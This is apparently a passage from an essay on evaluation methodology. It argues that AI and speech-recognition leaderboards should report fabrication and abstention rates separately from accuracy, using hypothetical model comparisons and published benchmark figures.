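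Existing weights don't always settle which system is better. In the lexical score from Koudounas and colleagues, an inserted word counts 1.67 times as much as a substituted one. A buyer who applied that ratio to fabrications and ordinary errors would find Y slightly better if abstentions weren't penalised, and X slightly better if they counted as much as errors. In the NER model for subtitles, a serious error counts four times as much as a minor one, and with that ratio Y would be better in both cases. Koudounas and colleagues acknowledge that no set of weights can be best for every use of speech recognition.

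The harm done by wrong answers also varies within a single task. Kalai and colleagues observe that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. For the lift, a limit that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low.

Not penalizing abstentions makes the comparison between X and Y simple, but it would be a bad rule for a leaderboard, because a model that never answered would have a total penalty of zero and beat both. If a fabrication counts as ten ordinary errors, Y beats a model that never answers only if an abstention counts as more than about 0.13 ordinary errors, and X only if it counts as more than about 0.36. A published score should therefore always include a penalty for failing to answer a question when the evidence is available.

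The test results also need adjusting to the conditions in which people will use the model. A tenth of the test items had no document, but missing documents may be much rarer in practice. If 1% of real inputs are missing, the expected number of fabrications per 1,000 items is

X: 990 × 3% + 10 × 60% = about 36

Y: 990 × 0.33% + 10 × 5% = about 4

Pooling all 1,000 test items would instead give 87 fabrications for X and 8 for Y, more than twice as many as each would produce in use. Testers should therefore publish the two rates separately, so that readers can weight them by their own share of missing inputs. If the document is missing for 1% of inputs, X and Y break even when a fabrication counts as about 1.24 ordinary errors, down from 1.5, because Y does much better when the document is missing.

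Some tasks call for invention. A model asked for a short story would fail the task if it refused to make up characters. Testers should leave such requests out of the fabrication count, or count only departures from facts that the user supplied, such as the heroine's name. An advertisement is a mixed case, because the model can invent the slogan but not the product's battery life. A test meant to reduce fabrication could include a few creative requests to check that the model will still invent when a task calls for it.

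### Separate figures or one score

Koudounas and colleagues did not combine their four speech scores into one, arguing that a combined score would hide which kinds of error a model makes. Their results support this. Of the 12 models they tested, Microsoft's Phi-4 had the lowest average word error rate (WER), at 12.07%, but was not the best on any of the four scores. Qwen2.5-Omni had the best lexical and semantic scores, Parakeet the best phonetic score and Granite the best morphological score. Someone choosing a recogniser for medical notes might reasonably prefer Qwen2.5-Omni, which made smaller changes to the meaning.

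Any weighted sum has the same weakness as accuracy. If the penalty is 0 for an abstention, 1 for an ordinary error and 2 for a fabrication, X has a total penalty of 99 and Y has 87. A third model with 87 ordinary errors and no fabrications would also total 87, as would one with 43 fabrications and one ordinary error. A buyer couldn't tell from the total which of these models they were getting.

But even advocates of separate figures have to combine some of them. Each of the four scores from Koudounas and colleagues is a weighted sum of several smaller measures. They say that listing them all separately would make the results harder to interpret and act on.

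Kalai and colleagues have a different objection to relying on extra figures. They argue that adding hallucination tests will achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing, because developers choose models by their main scores. A model that abstains more might do well on one new test but lose points on dozens of established ones. They want the stated penalties built into the main benchmarks instead.

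Some evidence suggests that people ignore separate figures. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often quote only SimpleQA's accuracy, although its creators did not intend it to be used this way. HELM, a collection of hundreds of language-model evaluations, includes some questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer. But because of limits on cost and attention, people use much smaller leaderboards in place of the whole collection, and the one HELM features first gives little or no credit for admitting ignorance.

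The choice of main score can also affect whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. The double-answer check lowered all four models' accuracy on SimpleQA, but it looks worthwhile when the same answers are scored by subtracting one point for each wrong answer. With the check, GPT-5's average score then rises from 0.05 to 0.28, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21.

However, penalizing all wrong answers equally would not reveal Y's advantage. On the items with evidence, X has more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher whatever the penalty. Y's advantage appears only if testers penalize fabrications more than ordinary errors, which requires them to tell the two apart.

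Adding the items without evidence to the main test would help Y, but the result would then depend on how many there were. With one point off for each wrong answer and no points for abstaining, X scores 678 on all 1,000 test items and Y scores 703. If items without evidence made up only 1% of the test, X would lead by about 806 to 778. Two benchmarks with the same scoring rule could therefore rank the models differently because they include different shares of these items, which the final score doesn't show.

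The two proposals are compatible because testers can publish both the counts and a main score, stating the penalties the score uses. The score gives developers a reason to reduce fabrication, and the counts let anyone who disagrees with the penalties calculate a different score. This also addresses the objection that a full report has too many numbers, since most readers would need only the main score, the accuracy and the two fabrication rates, and the rest could go in a table.

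Anthropic reports that on factual questions without outside sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower. Reporting the counts of correct and incorrect answers is useful because they show that the new model answers more often, which readers could miss if they saw only its higher accuracy or its slightly lower net score.

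### What leaderboards report now

The main speech leaderboards still report no fabrication rate. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* ranks recognisers by average WER. In their paper on the leaderboard, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) list 86 models as of March 2026. They note that earlier comparisons had found WER alone insufficient, but they add only speed.

The ten best models in the paper have average WERs between 5.42% and 6.05%, a range of 0.63 percentage points. One invented ten-word sentence about every 1,600 words would account for that difference.

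Five of the recognisers on the leaderboard also appear in HALAS, the dataset in which people listened for invented words:

| Recogniser | Average WER, Open ASR Leaderboard | Segments with hallucinations, HALAS |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 6.05% | 33.7% |
| Canary-1B | 6.50% | 33.6% |
| CrisperWhisper | 6.67% | 21.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 23.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 7.83% | 29.4% |

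The two models with the lowest WER on the leaderboard hallucinated in the most HALAS segments. Some of this reversal comes from the recordings, because HALAS segments are unusually difficult and Whisper large-v3 had the lowest WER on those too. Still, a buyer worried about invented text could easily choose the wrong model by relying on the leaderboard.

Artificial Analysis runs a rival speech leaderboard. Its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes measures of WER, speed, price and how often a recogniser attributes words to the wrong speaker. Insertions count towards the WER but are not reported separately. The speaker measure can't detect invented words, because it checks only the words in the reference transcript. The *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* describes WER as the percentage of "words transcribed incorrectly", which could mislead readers, because WER also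 counts invented words that nobody spoke.

Language-model leaderboards do more to report fabrication. Besides the three AA-Omniscience scores, Artificial Analysis publishes a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The benchmark's current version checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a "material hallucination", even if it meets every other requirement. This combined score penalizes fabrication very heavily, which may suit legal work, where one invented precedent can ruin a filing. But it doesn't distinguish a model that fabricates from one that does poor work without inventing anything, so it should have a fabrication count beside it.

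Google's FACTS benchmark reports how often a model hedges as well as how often it is right. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends that journalists look at the hedging rate, since a model that hedges more may be more useful to them than one that always answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's separate figures for factual and input hallucinations. These come closer to a full report, but they don't divide wrong factual answers into ordinary errors and fabrications.

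Leaderboards can already let readers choose their own weights. In May 2026, Hugging Face added about 30 hours of private recordings to its speech leaderboard to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the default average leaves these recordings out, but readers can include them and see how far each model moves up or down. A similar control could let readers set the penalty for a fabrication, but Hugging Face would first have to count fabrications for every model.
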